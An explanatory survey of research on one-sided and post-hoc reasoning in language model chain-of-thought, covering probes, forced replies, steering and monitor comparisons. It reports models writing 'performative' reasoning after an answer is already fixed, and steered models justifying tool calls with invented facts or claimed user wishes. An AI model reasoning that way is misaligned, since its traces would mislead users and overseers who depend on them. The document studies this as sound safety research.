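# Evidence search and one-sided reasoning in language model chain-of-thought

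## What it means for a model to search for evidence while reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many models write out reasoning before they answer a question, and researchers call that text the chain-of-thought, or the trace. A trace often reads like an investigation in which the model lists facts, proposes an answer, checks it, and sometimes switches to a different one. It may be a real investigation, or it may be a case built around an answer that the model favoured from the start. "Favoured" here means only that the model gave this answer the highest probability. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the reasoning, because a trace that contains only supporting points looks much the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

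### How a trace comes about

Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the network takes in the question and everything the model has written so far, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each token therefore depends on all the earlier ones. As Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thought Anchors*, a reasoning model takes its own output as input.

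In one of their examples, they asked a model how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by multiplying five digits by four bits each and pursued the answer "20 bits". The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero is dropped. Once "20 bits" is in the trace, it is part of the input for every later sentence, including any meant to check it.

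Chain-of-thought began as a way of prompting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples before a question, each with its steps written out, and the model then wrote out its own steps. This more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models they tried on a set of math word problems. When the reasoning came after the answer instead, accuracy was roughly the same as with plain prompting. So the steps helped when they came early enough to affect the answer.

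A reasoning model differs from a prompted one in its training. Its developers have trained it, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long traces before answering, and many products offer this behaviour as a "thinking mode" that users can switch on. Four technical terms recur in the research on such models:

- *Reinforcement learning on checkable answers* has a model attempt a question several times, marks each attempt 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and adjusts the model so that successful attempts become more likely; *ReSyn* (2026) describes it under its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
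- *Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to reproduce example outputs that its developers have selected.
- *Distillation* trains one model, often a smaller one, on outputs from another.
- A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as the coming answer, from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally on the way to its next token.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) is an influential account of the first method. DeepSeek-AI trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by rewarding correct final answers and correct formatting, without constraining the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The traces grew longer and came to include verification, reflection and attempts at alternative approaches, and the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. In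 a supplement to the journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek-AI suggests that it skipped supervised fine-tuning at the start partly because example solutions written by people often leave out explicit reflection and verification.

For each question, the method samples a group of attempts, 16 in this case, and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers are right, and formatting makes no difference, each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then makes the whole attempt more likely if its score is positive and less likely if it is negative. A correct answer gets the same reward whether or not the model first considered the alternatives fairly, so this training can favour the search for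 counter-evidence only to the extent that the search produces more correct answers.

### Three places where evidence can come from

In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) use the word "reasoning" only for cases that require a search. In their formal version, a reasoner moves through a series of states, each computed from the one before, and halts at the first state that meets some stopping condition. This is a search because the next step and the decision to stop both depend on what the reasoner has found so far, not because there are many steps. A single pass through the network has a fixed depth, so it cannot continue until the stopping condition is met, whereas a trace can store partial results and grow as long as the problem requires.

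Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "My houseplant's leaves are turning yellow. Am I giving it too little water?" The model can draw on its memory, documents and tests.

A model can recall facts that training left in its weights, such as that thirsty plants go yellow and that overwatered plants do too. Recall adds no information from outside the model, but a fact or derivation that appears in the trace can still change the answer. In the binary number example above, writing out the leading digit is enough to rule out 20. An ideal reasoner would gain nothing from recalling a fact, because it would have taken everything it knew into account before writing a word.

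Documents come from the user or from a search tool. Here they might be a care guide for the species or the owner's record of each watering. Tests differ because the model chooses a question and gets the answer from what happens in the world. The chatbot can ask the owner to push a finger into the soil and report whether it is damp. A model that writes software can run its program on an input it chooses.

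How much an outside observer can establish about a model's search depends on which of the three sources the model used. When the model relies on recall, it is hard to prove that it left something out, because nobody can list everything it might have recalled. When it searches a fixed set of documents, an observer can compare the documents available with the ones it opened. Tests are the clearest case, because an observer can work out beforehand which results would count against the favoured answer, then check whether the model chose a test that could produce them.

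### What "evidence against" means

Probability theory makes this exact. Write H for the favoured answer and E for a finding. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is:

odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. E is evidence for H if the ratio is above 1, evidence against H if it is below 1, and irrelevant to H if it is exactly 1, however well E seems to fit H.

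Say the model starts with odds of 3 to 1 that the plant gets too little water, a probability of 75%. The owner then reports that the soil is still wet a week after the last watering. Suppose wet soil would occur in 10% of cases if the plant were short of water and in 60% if something else were wrong. The likelihood ratio is 1/6, so the new odds are 3 × 1/6, or 1 to 2, and the probability drops to 33%. If yellow leaves are as common among overwatered plants as among underwatered ones, their likelihood ratio is 1 and they don't change the odds. Mentioning them five times in the trace to support the answer would not make it any more probable.

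Evidence can count against an answer without overturning it. If the model had started at 9 to 1 in favour of too little water, the same wet soil would have lowered the odds to 1.5 to 1, still in its favour. So if the answer survives, that alone doesn't show that the model ignored the soil. To judge that, a reader has to check whether the model's confidence fell, and by roughly how much.

Multiplication also gives the same product in any order, so early evidence should have no advantage over late evidence of equal strength. A reasoner that follows the rule cannot predict from its current beliefs which way its belief will move on average. This is called the martingale property.

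### Confirmation bias, and the stages at which it can enter

People tend to depart from this standard by seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what they already believe. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, reviewed several decades of experiments on this tendency. A more recent glossary entry, FORRT's *Confirmation bias*, also includes recall, which is useful for language models because so much of what they write comes from memory. Nickerson distinguishes the bias, which the reasoner does not intend and may not notice, from open advocacy, such as a lawyer deliberately arguing one side. People also test hypotheses one-sidedly when they have no stake in whether those hypotheses are true.

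It is hard to establish what a language model intends or is aware of, and most of the research doesn't need to. Researchers can compare what the model looked for, and what it did with what it found, with what an even-handed search would have involved. A search can be one-sided in what the model looks for, how it weighs what it finds, and when it stops.

Searching for evidence is the first step. The chatbot that starts from the explanation "too little water" may recall the symptoms of drought, search for "underwatered houseplant yellow leaves", and ask the owner whether the leaf tips are dry. Each step is reasonable, but together they leave the rival explanation unexamined. People do the same when they test a rule mainly on cases that fit it, a pattern the psychologist Peter Wason made famous in 1960. But in one study that Nickerson describes, participants could give reasons for the opposing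 view when an experimenter asked for them, though they tended not to do so unprompted.

This kind of search can mislead even a model that weighs each finding correctly. A model that looks for five points in favour of drought will probably find five, whatever is wrong with the plant. Finding them is then about equally likely whether or not drought is the cause, so by the rule above it should hardly change the odds. But the evidence will look overwhelming if the model treats the points as five independent discoveries.

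A model can also go wrong by giving too little weight to evidence against its answer. The plant's owner mentions that the soil is wet, and the model reasons that the surface can stay damp while the roots are dry. That is possible, but the model is applying two standards if it looks for such explanations only when a finding goes against its answer, and takes dry leaf tips at face value. Nickerson describes an experiment by Peterson and DuCharme that isolates the effect of an early opinion. People saw coloured chips and judged which of two urns they came from. The first 30 draws favoured one urn and the next 30 favoured the other, so the evidence was even after 60. Participants still leaned towards the urn that the early draws had suggested.

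A search also involves deciding when to stop. The chatbot may write "yellow leaves are a classic sign of underwatering" and answer without asking about the soil. Nickerson reports a prevailing opinion among researchers that people often end a search too soon, at the first plausible explanation. The stages also affect one another. Someone who settles on a conclusion too early may keep gathering material to support it, and grow more confident with each addition. A long trace therefore does not prove that the search was thorough, because the model may have settled on its conclusion early and written the rest to support it.

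There is evidence that at least the first two stages are affected in models too. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) estimated a model's prior belief from the probabilities it gave when it answered directly. Examining the two stages separately, they found that prior belief was related both to how the model wrote its reasoning and to how it got from that reasoning to an answer. Their analysis is correlational, and belief and reasoning can also agree because both draw on the same correct knowledge, so the finding alone does not show that every such agreement is a fault.

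### Short traces and correct answers

It is often reasonable for a model to look at one side briefly and stop. Nwadike and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about where Sammy might go to be where the people are, with "populated areas" among the options. The association between people and populated areas is enough to answer it, so a trace that also argued for the desert would waste the reader's time.

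If the odds are 999 to 1 in favour of an answer, even a finding that is twenty times more likely if the answer is wrong leaves them at about 50 to 1. A model has little to gain from searching if nothing it could plausibly find would change its reply. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that written reasoning brought very small gains or reduced accuracy on their easiest arithmetic problems, which needed only a single step. The consequences of a mistake also matter. Nickerson describes an employer who suspects that extroverts make the best salespeople and checks only the extroverts. This is a poor test of the theory, since introverts might sell just as well, but it is good enough if she only wants to avoid hiring bad salespeople.

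All of this depends on the 999 to 1 odds being justified. A model that is confident for bad reasons will cut its search short in the cases where searching would have helped, and its trace will look the same as a sensible short one. Telling the two apart requires knowing how often the model is right when it is that confident.

Counting correct answers does not avoid these difficulties, because very different procedures can reach the same score. Suppose a model's first guess is right 90% of the time. If it never looks further, it scores 90%. If it instead looks for counter-evidence on every question, and this corrects half of its wrong guesses but changes one in twenty of its right guesses to wrong answers, it gains 5 percentage points, loses 4.5, and scores 90.5%. A test of a few hundred questions could not reliably distinguish these two procedures.

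A single correct answer doesn't show that the search was fair either. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces that ended in the right answer and found two that had reached it by coincidence. A wrong answer may also follow a fair search that found misleading evidence.

Reading the trace helps, but it does not settle the matter either, because a trace can leave out what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes a model that miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step without mentioning the error or the correction. A trace may also mention an objection that has no influence on the answer. Nwadike and colleagues propose testing for influence directly by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. In the plant example, this would mean editing "the soil is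 wet" to "the soil is dry" and letting the model continue. If it gives the same advice with the same confidence either way, the report about the soil played no part in the answer.

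## Detecting an answer the model holds before it has finished reasoning

A model can argue for an answer from the first line of its trace only if it already leans towards that answer when it starts writing. To show this, researchers have to identify the initial answer (the one the model favoured before or early in its reasoning) and when the model settled on it. The text is weak evidence of either, because a model can write "let me go through the options" whether it gives them equal probability or puts 95% on one.

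### Four ways to measure an initial answer

- A *direct reply* is what the model answers when researchers tell it not to reason first.
- A *forced reply* comes from partway through a trace. Researchers cut the trace off, add text that opens the final answer, and let the model complete it. They can repeat this after every sentence.
- A *probe* predicts the final answer from the model's activations, without asking the model for anything.
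- The *first candidate* is the first answer that appears in the trace itself, which researchers extract from the text.

These can give different results. Suppose a model gets the earlier question about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, with the options 16, 19, 20 and 24. It picks 19, which is correct, when told to answer immediately. When it reasons, the first answer it writes is 20, as in the earlier trace, and forcing it to answer at that point also gives 20. A probe at the end of the question assigns 55% probability to 19 and 40% to 20. Later in its reasoning, the model corrects for the leading zero and gives 19 as its final answer.

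The model dropped its initial answer after finding evidence against it if we take the first candidate as that answer, but its final answer matched its initial one if we take the direct reply instead. The choice of measurement can therefore decide whether a trace counts as self-correction or as confirmation.

Real traces show similar disagreements. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) cut traces for four- and six-digit additions after each step and made the model give the sum immediately. The models, three training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, could often give the right sum before any reasoning. Their accuracy fell sharply when traces were cut after the first few steps, then recovered near the end. Dalton warns against concluding from this drop that the models had lost the answer. Cutting a trace after one column of the addition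 can lead the model to give a partial result, even if its activations still hold enough information for the full sum.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, probed Qwen3-32B over the first few tokens of its reasoning on 12 tasks. On almost all of them, the probe was less accurate than the model's direct reply.

### How researchers train a probe

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) describe a simple method for predicting whether a reasoning model will call a tool, which means passing part of a task to an outside program such as a weather service.

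1. They ran the model on a set of requests and noted whether it called a tool each time.
2. They recorded the activations at chosen points, including the moment just before the first reasoning token. Each recording is a long list of numbers, x.
3. They fitted a list of weights, w, so that σ(w·x) came close to 1 when the model went on to call a tool and close to 0 when it did not. Here w·x is a weighted sum of the activations, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) turns it into a probability.
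4. They tested the probe on requests that they had left out of the fitting.

The label in the first step is what the model did, whether or not it was right, so a good probe should also predict the model's mistakes. The same method works for other labels, such as whether a model is reasoning towards an answer that a hint in the prompt suggested.

The test score was the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random request on which the model called a tool above a random one on which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Before the first reasoning token, the probes for Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B scored above 0.90 on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark combinations. Scores dipped about 5% of the way into the trace and returned to nearly 1 by its end. The probe's early prediction matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning more than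 80% of the time.

A probe like this reads one token at a time, which is not always enough. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, from any point in a long trace, which of four options a model would choose. A linear probe averaged 32% accuracy, while an attention probe, which combines earlier tokens using learned weights, averaged 88%.

A more flexible probe might compute answers itself instead of reading them from the model's activations. Boppana and colleagues therefore trained another attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28%, about chance. But any probe trained on random labels will do badly on new questions. The control can expose a flaw in the evaluation, but it cannot show whether the successful probe reads an answer already in the activations or computes one from other information there.

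### Early answers on easy and hard questions

The main experiments in *Reasoning Theater* used two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). Both answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer.

At each point in a trace, Boppana and colleagues compared an attention probe, a forced reply and a monitor. The monitor was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the trace so far and predicted which option the reasoning model would choose. It could reply "N/A" if the text did not yet favour one.

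On MMLU, the probe and the forced replies predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved gradually together. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy changed over the trace, where a value near 0 means that they improved at similar rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The difference between the benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

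The probes were trained only on MMLU, so they might do worse on GPQA-Diamond simply because they transferred badly. But forced replies, which need no training, showed the same pattern. Xu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. In one of their tasks, the model had to count how often a digit appears in a sequence and say whether the total is even or odd. Their probe's accuracy stayed at about 50% until the model had counted nearly all the digits, then jumped above 90%.

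Probe accuracy also rose with model size. Averaged over whole traces on MMLU, it was 55% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, 73% for one with 32 billion, and 88% for the full model. Small models may need to reason through questions that a large model can answer from memory.

Boppana and colleagues call a trace "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 was asked to choose the meaning of "New World Order" from four options. The probe put over 90% probability on one option before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times while the probe's reading stayed the same. The word "performative" suggests an intention to mislead, which the measurements do not establish. Part of the gap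 between the probe and the monitor comes from the monitor's instructions to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early.

In a contrasting case, DeepSeek-R1 had to predict the output of a Python 3 print statement. The probe initially predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model began discussing the difference between the two versions. It then corrected itself in the text, and the probe's prediction switched to the new answer at around the same time. A confident probe reading therefore did not mean that the model had stopped responding to evidence.

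Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark every step where the model backtracked, had a sudden realization or reconsidered. They compared the 215 MMLU traces in which the probe's confidence never fell below 90% with the other 307. The high-confidence traces had 20 such steps per thousand, and the others had 45. GPT-OSS showed a similar difference, 53 against 96. The steps were about half as common in the high-confidence traces, which is a weaker result than the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. An easy question could also produce both a steady probe reading and few reasons to backtrack.

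A closer test measured whether reconsiderations occurred near large shifts in the probe's reading. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, they were about twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift as in other stretches. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed substantially with the length of the window and the threshold for a large shift. A reader therefore can't take a particular "wait" as a sign that the model's answer is changing.

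The probe can also save tokens, because software can stop the reasoning once the probe is confident enough. Boppana and colleagues report savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. In the settings they detail, stopping DeepSeek-R1 at 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of tokens, and stopping at 80% on GPQA-Diamond saved 50%. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy, so a model that would have answered 90 of 100 questions correctly would still get about 87 right. In the remaining cases, either the probe misread the model or the skipped reasoning would have corrected a mistake.

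### Steering: changing the early signal

A probe shows that activations and answers go together. To test whether the activations help cause the answer, researchers can change them and see what the model does, a method called steering. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations recorded just before the reasoning on requests where the model called a tool, and did the same for requests where it did not. The difference between the averages is the steering vector:

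v = (average when the model called a tool) − (average when it did not)

They then added αv to the activations h at one layer while the model read the request and wrote its response. A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool and a negative α pushes it away, with a stronger effect when α is larger in magnitude.

They report in their summary that steering flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The rates below are for the strongest steering they tried, with reasoning switched on. Each comes from 100 requests that they had not used for the probe or the vector.

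| Model | Benchmark | Stopped calling a tool | Started calling a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control they steered with a vector for an unrelated choice, between true and false in logic puzzles. It flipped no decisions.

Steering changed the reasoning traces as well as the decisions. One user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model responded that it could not play music. With steering, its reasoning noted the same mismatch but still concluded that it should set the volume to 100. Two other language models compared steered and unsteered responses and sorted the changes into categories. On When2Call, they agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool.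 In 53 of these, the model justified the call with invented facts, default values or user wishes. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. When steering pushed the model away from calling a tool, its reasoning was more often long and hesitant. For a request to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton, it went over whether the city's name needed a state and decided against a search that it would normally have run.

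These results show that a model can write fluent reasons for a choice caused by steering. They don't measure how often an unsteered model rationalizes its choices. The vector was also active at every token, including those that began the tool call, so it may have affected the final choice directly rather than through the reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, acknowledge the same ambiguity in their own steering experiments and suggest switching the vector off before the model states its answer.

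One comparison by Esakkiraja and colleagues suggests that the reasoning did affect the decision. On When2Call, the strongest push towards calling a tool flipped 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning on and 29% with it off. If the trace only reported a decision the model had already made, reasoning should have made little difference. However, the longer response also gave the vector more tokens to act on, which could explain some of the gap.

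### From "decodable" to "decided"

A probe can predict a model's answer for several reasons other than the model having already decided.

A probe that predicts a model's answer before the model reasons may be detecting a leaning that the model would still give up. Cox and colleagues studied five models that had no special training in long reasoning. In one task, the models judged whether a sentence contained an anachronism, such as a soldier at Iwo Jima with an iPhone. Probes predicted the answers almost perfectly before the reasoning began. The models hardly needed the reasoning, since replacing it with an ellipsis changed only 2% to 14% of answers. But when the researchers replaced it with reasoning containing a small error that implied the opposite answer, 52% to 78% of answers changed.

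A probe may also be detecting a property of the question rather than an answer the model already holds. Some requests in the tool-use benchmarks come with no suitable tool, and if the activations represent this mismatch, a probe could predict that the model won't call a tool even if the model has not yet decided what to do. Cox and colleagues interpret their probes in a similar way, as picking up general concepts such as "implausible" rather than a stored "my answer is A". *ChainSearch* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a final answer will be correct, and such a probe could do fairly well just by detecting how hard the problem is.

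A probe might also be detecting the correct answer rather than the model's own answer, since a model that knows the correct answer will usually give it. Questions that the model gets wrong help distinguish these possibilities. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) examined 102 questions that Qwen3-8B answered incorrectly. Their probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time, so it was not simply detecting the correct answer.

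The same work identifies a less obvious alternative, which is that the probe may be detecting the word the model is about to write. Just before a model writes "Option B", its activations must contain the information needed to write "B", whether it is about to accept that option or reject it. Han and colleagues trained two probes on the same positions, immediately before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate in a synthetic puzzle. One probe predicted the candidate the model was about to name and was right 97% of the time. The other predicted the final answer and was right 22% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing.

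The order was reversed for Qwen3-8B on MMLU, where the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points and the probe for the next option beat its baseline by 23. The final answer was also readable before any option letter had appeared in the trace. Model, task and type of probe all differed between the two experiments, so Han and colleagues could not say what caused the reversal. They advise training both probes and checking that the final answer is still readable where the model is about to name a different option.

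### When an answer becomes stable

A model's preference for an answer should count as a decision only if it lasts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measure this without a probe. For yes-or-no questions, they compute δ = log P(yes) − log P(no) from the model's own probabilities at each point in its reasoning. They date the commitment to the earliest point where |δ| is at least 2 (a preference of about 88%) and from which the preferred answer always matches the final one.

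In short arithmetic tasks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct committed to an answer on average 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared in its response, which was typically after about 35 to 55 tokens. Some of the answers it committed to early were wrong.

Dalton used a stricter test, which required the forced reply to be correct at a given point in the trace and at every later point. Halfway through the additions, at most 19% of traces passed, although many models could give the sum before they started. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that answers settled earlier. They took a forced reply after every sentence and identified the sentence that raised the model's confidence the most. This point came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma 4 26B, depending on the task, and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS 20B.

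The studies used different tasks and definitions. Scalena and colleagues' figures also cover only questions that the model could not answer correctly without reasoning.

Even when a probe's reading is stable, what it detects may not cause the model's answer. Dalton's probes could read whether a column in an addition carried a 1 to the next, but altering the activations to reverse the carry produced the sum implied by that reversal in at most 12.5% of cases. Zhang and colleagues could shift δ by steering, but this did not reliably change the model's written answer. For GPT-OSS 20B, Cox and colleagues' probe scored above 0.9 on anachronisms, yet steering along its direction had almost no more effect than steering in a random direction.

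There is also positive evidence from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), where removing the direction associated with the answer changed whether the model was correct in up to 23% of cases for one small model on mathematics and up to 55% for a larger one on a logic task. But any large change to the activations can disrupt a model. In Cox and colleagues' experiments, pushing the activations strongly in random directions flipped close to half of all yes-or-no answers, about the rate that guessing would produce. To count as evidence, an intervention must therefore have a larger effect than a random one of the same size.

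### Evidence that later text is idle or one-sided

Reasoning text is idle if the model would give the same answer without it. Scalena and colleagues tested this by altering numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to competition mathematics problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the point where the model committed to an answer, it kept that answer in 95% of runs. When they instead changed 20% of the numbers before that point and cut the trace off there, it kept its answer in 61%.

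The comparison somewhat favours the later text, because in that condition the model could still see the intact reasoning that had led to its answer. When the researchers altered half of the later numbers, 28% of answers changed, so the later text had some influence, though much less than the earlier text.

Further reasoning can also leave an answer unchanged because the model checked its work and found nothing wrong. Adding up a bill a second time is useful even if the total stays the same, because it could have caught a mistake. To test whether the model is really checking, researchers would have to plant an error in the reasoning that led to the answer, let the model continue, and see how often it finds the error.

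Whether reasoning text is one-sided is a separate question from whether it affects the answer. DeepSeek-R1's three passes over the "New World Order" options had no visible effect on its answer, but they covered every option. The text about "Baby Shark" supported one action and may well have helped cause it. Showing that reasoning is one-sided requires examining how the model treats considerations for and against its initial answer.

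One test would be to insert equally strong findings for and against the model's initial answer. Suppose one finding is four times as likely if the initial answer is right, and another is four times as likely if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, they should move δ by the same amount, log 4 or about 1.4, in opposite directions. If δ regularly moved by 1.4 for the supporting finding but 0.5 for the opposing one, the model would be giving too little weight to evidence against its answer.

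That test covers how a model weighs evidence, but not which evidence it looks for. To test the search, researchers could change the model's initial leaning while keeping the question the same, then compare the considerations it raises. Esakkiraja and colleagues came close to this. Given the same request and tools, their steered model found reasons for a tool call it had previously rejected. But the steering vector remained active while the model wrote, so it could have shaped each sentence directly. Steering the model only up to its first reasoning token would show whether an early leaning is enough to bias the search.

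## How a first answer shapes the reasoning that follows

Researchers can use steering to change which answer a model leans toward. They can also study the model without steering it, by finding the first answer in each reasoning trace and checking whether the rest of the trace changes it.

### What models write after their first answer

The largest study of this kind is *First Try Matters* by Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025). They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on problems from five mathematics benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, Olympiad Bench and Math500). Another language model marked every line in each trace that stated a candidate answer or came within one trivial step of it. People reviewed 426 of these marks and judged 94% correct.

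Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate and the next a reflection. They sort reflections into five types by what happens to the answer:

- a right answer stays right
- a wrong answer stays the same
- a wrong answer becomes right
- a wrong answer becomes a different wrong answer
- a right answer becomes wrong

In this study, a reflection is confirmatory if a right answer stays right or the model repeats the same wrong answer, and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens, but final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first candidates.

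Newer measurements also show that models write a lot of text after first reaching their final answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) took a trial answer at every step from five reasoning models and looked for the earliest one that matched the final answer. Between 41% and 52% of tokens came after that point. Some traces may have moved to another answer and come back, so this later text does not necessarily all repeat a settled conclusion.

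### What a high rate of confirmation shows

Most first answers in this study were right, and a good check of a right answer should confirm it, so the 90% figure is not strong evidence that models only look for support.

Suppose a model attempts 100 problems, gets 80 right on the first try, and writes four reflections after every first answer. If it checks perfectly, it fixes each of the 20 wrong answers in the first reflection and confirms the corrected answer in the other three. Only 20 of its 400 reflections are corrective, and the other 95% are confirmatory. If it always repeated its first answer instead, all 400 would be confirmatory. A model with a confirmatory rate of "over 90%" could therefore be checking its answers very well or not at all.

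The counting method also raises the rate. Kang and colleagues instructed the marking model to record an answer again whenever it reappeared in the trace, even if only as the same number in a box. Some "reflections" may therefore contain no checking.

The overturn rate among wrong first answers is more informative. It is the share of traces with a wrong first answer that end with a right one. Checking can only fix wrong answers, so only these traces can show whether it works. If the model in the example finishes with 82 right answers instead of 80, the gain of 2 is small relative to all 100 problems, but it is a net correction of one in ten of the 20 wrong first answers.

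The word "net" matters because reflection can also change right answers to wrong ones. The model could reach 82 by correcting two answers and spoiling none, for an overturn rate of 10%, or by correcting six and spoiling four, for a rate of 30%.

Kang and colleagues' accuracy figures are enough to calculate net correction. Averaged over the five benchmarks, it ranges from about 7% for two small distilled models to 19% for Qwen3-8B. The results for Qwen3-8B differ greatly between benchmarks:

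| Benchmark | First answer right | Final answer right | Net correction of wrong first answers | Candidates per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% | 4.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% | 3.7 |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% | 5.8 |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% | 6.1 |
| Math500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% | 6.9 |

DeepSeek-R1-0528, the largest model, shows the same contrast, with a net correction of 67% on Math500 and 3% to 4% on the two AIME sets. The Math500 figure may be too high, because some apparent corrections could be marking errors. About 6% of the marks that people reviewed were mistaken, and only 7.8% of Qwen3-8B's first candidates on Math500 were marked wrong.

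A low overturn rate on AIME doesn't by itself show one-sided reasoning, because a model that cannot solve a problem will not find the right answer even if it searches fairly. The method also leaves out mistakes that the model catches before it states any answer. But the last column of the table suggests that checking is poorly targeted. As Kang and colleagues point out, the models returned to their answers more often on easier problems, where they had fewer mistakes to fix.

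The confirmatory text that follows a first answer also has some value. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, it used 30% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, which means about a quarter more wrong answers.

The overturn rate can be calculated directly from figures in *FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which compares the first full solution in a trace with later ones across five reasoning models. Later solutions fixed 5% to 8% of wrong first solutions on AIME 2025 and 1% to 4% on GPQA-Diamond, so 92% to 99% stayed wrong. The paper's text puts this share at 75% to 83%, but the total used for those percentages also includes right solutions that became wrong.

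Jiang and colleagues also found that later solutions changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Kang and colleagues' results on AIME 2025 suggest the opposite, since all eight models finished with higher accuracy than they started with. However, Kang and colleagues scored the model's final answer, whereas Jiang and colleagues scored the later solutions in the trace.

Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues distinguishes failing to notice an error from failing to act on it. They inserted text into Qwen3-8B's reasoning traces that flagged an early error. While the model was still working on its first solution, it properly corrected the error in 67% of cases. In later solutions, it did so in about 5% of cases, changed the wording but kept the faulty logic in 64%, and did not correct the error at all in 31%. This suggests that a finished solution is much harder to revise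 than one in progress. However, the error was also further back in the text by then, and the model had built more reasoning on it.

### Training on traces with more reflection

Kang and colleagues investigated why models trained on long, reflective traces do so well if reflections rarely change an answer. They fine-tuned two non-reasoning models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The researchers started from traces in which the correct answer appeared as a candidate more than six times. They cut each trace after its first candidate, after its second, and so on up to the sixth, then had the model that wrote the trace finish the response. This gave six training sets, one for each cutoff. Each set contained 28 million tokens, so sets with shorter traces covered more problems, from 3,405 in the set with the longest traces to 6,754 in the set with the shortest.

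With traces from Qwen3-8B, training on the longest version raised accuracy by 4.05 points over training on the shortest. More accurate first answers contributed 3.75 points of this gain, and later correction contributed 0.3. The split was more even with traces from DeepSeek-R1, where first answers contributed 2.65 points and later correction contributed 1.15.

Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra reflections expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem. The models may instead have learned to check their steps before stating an answer, and this method would attribute any benefit from that checking to the first answer. That explanation is less likely, though, because the models wrote about the same amount before their first answer whichever set they trained on.

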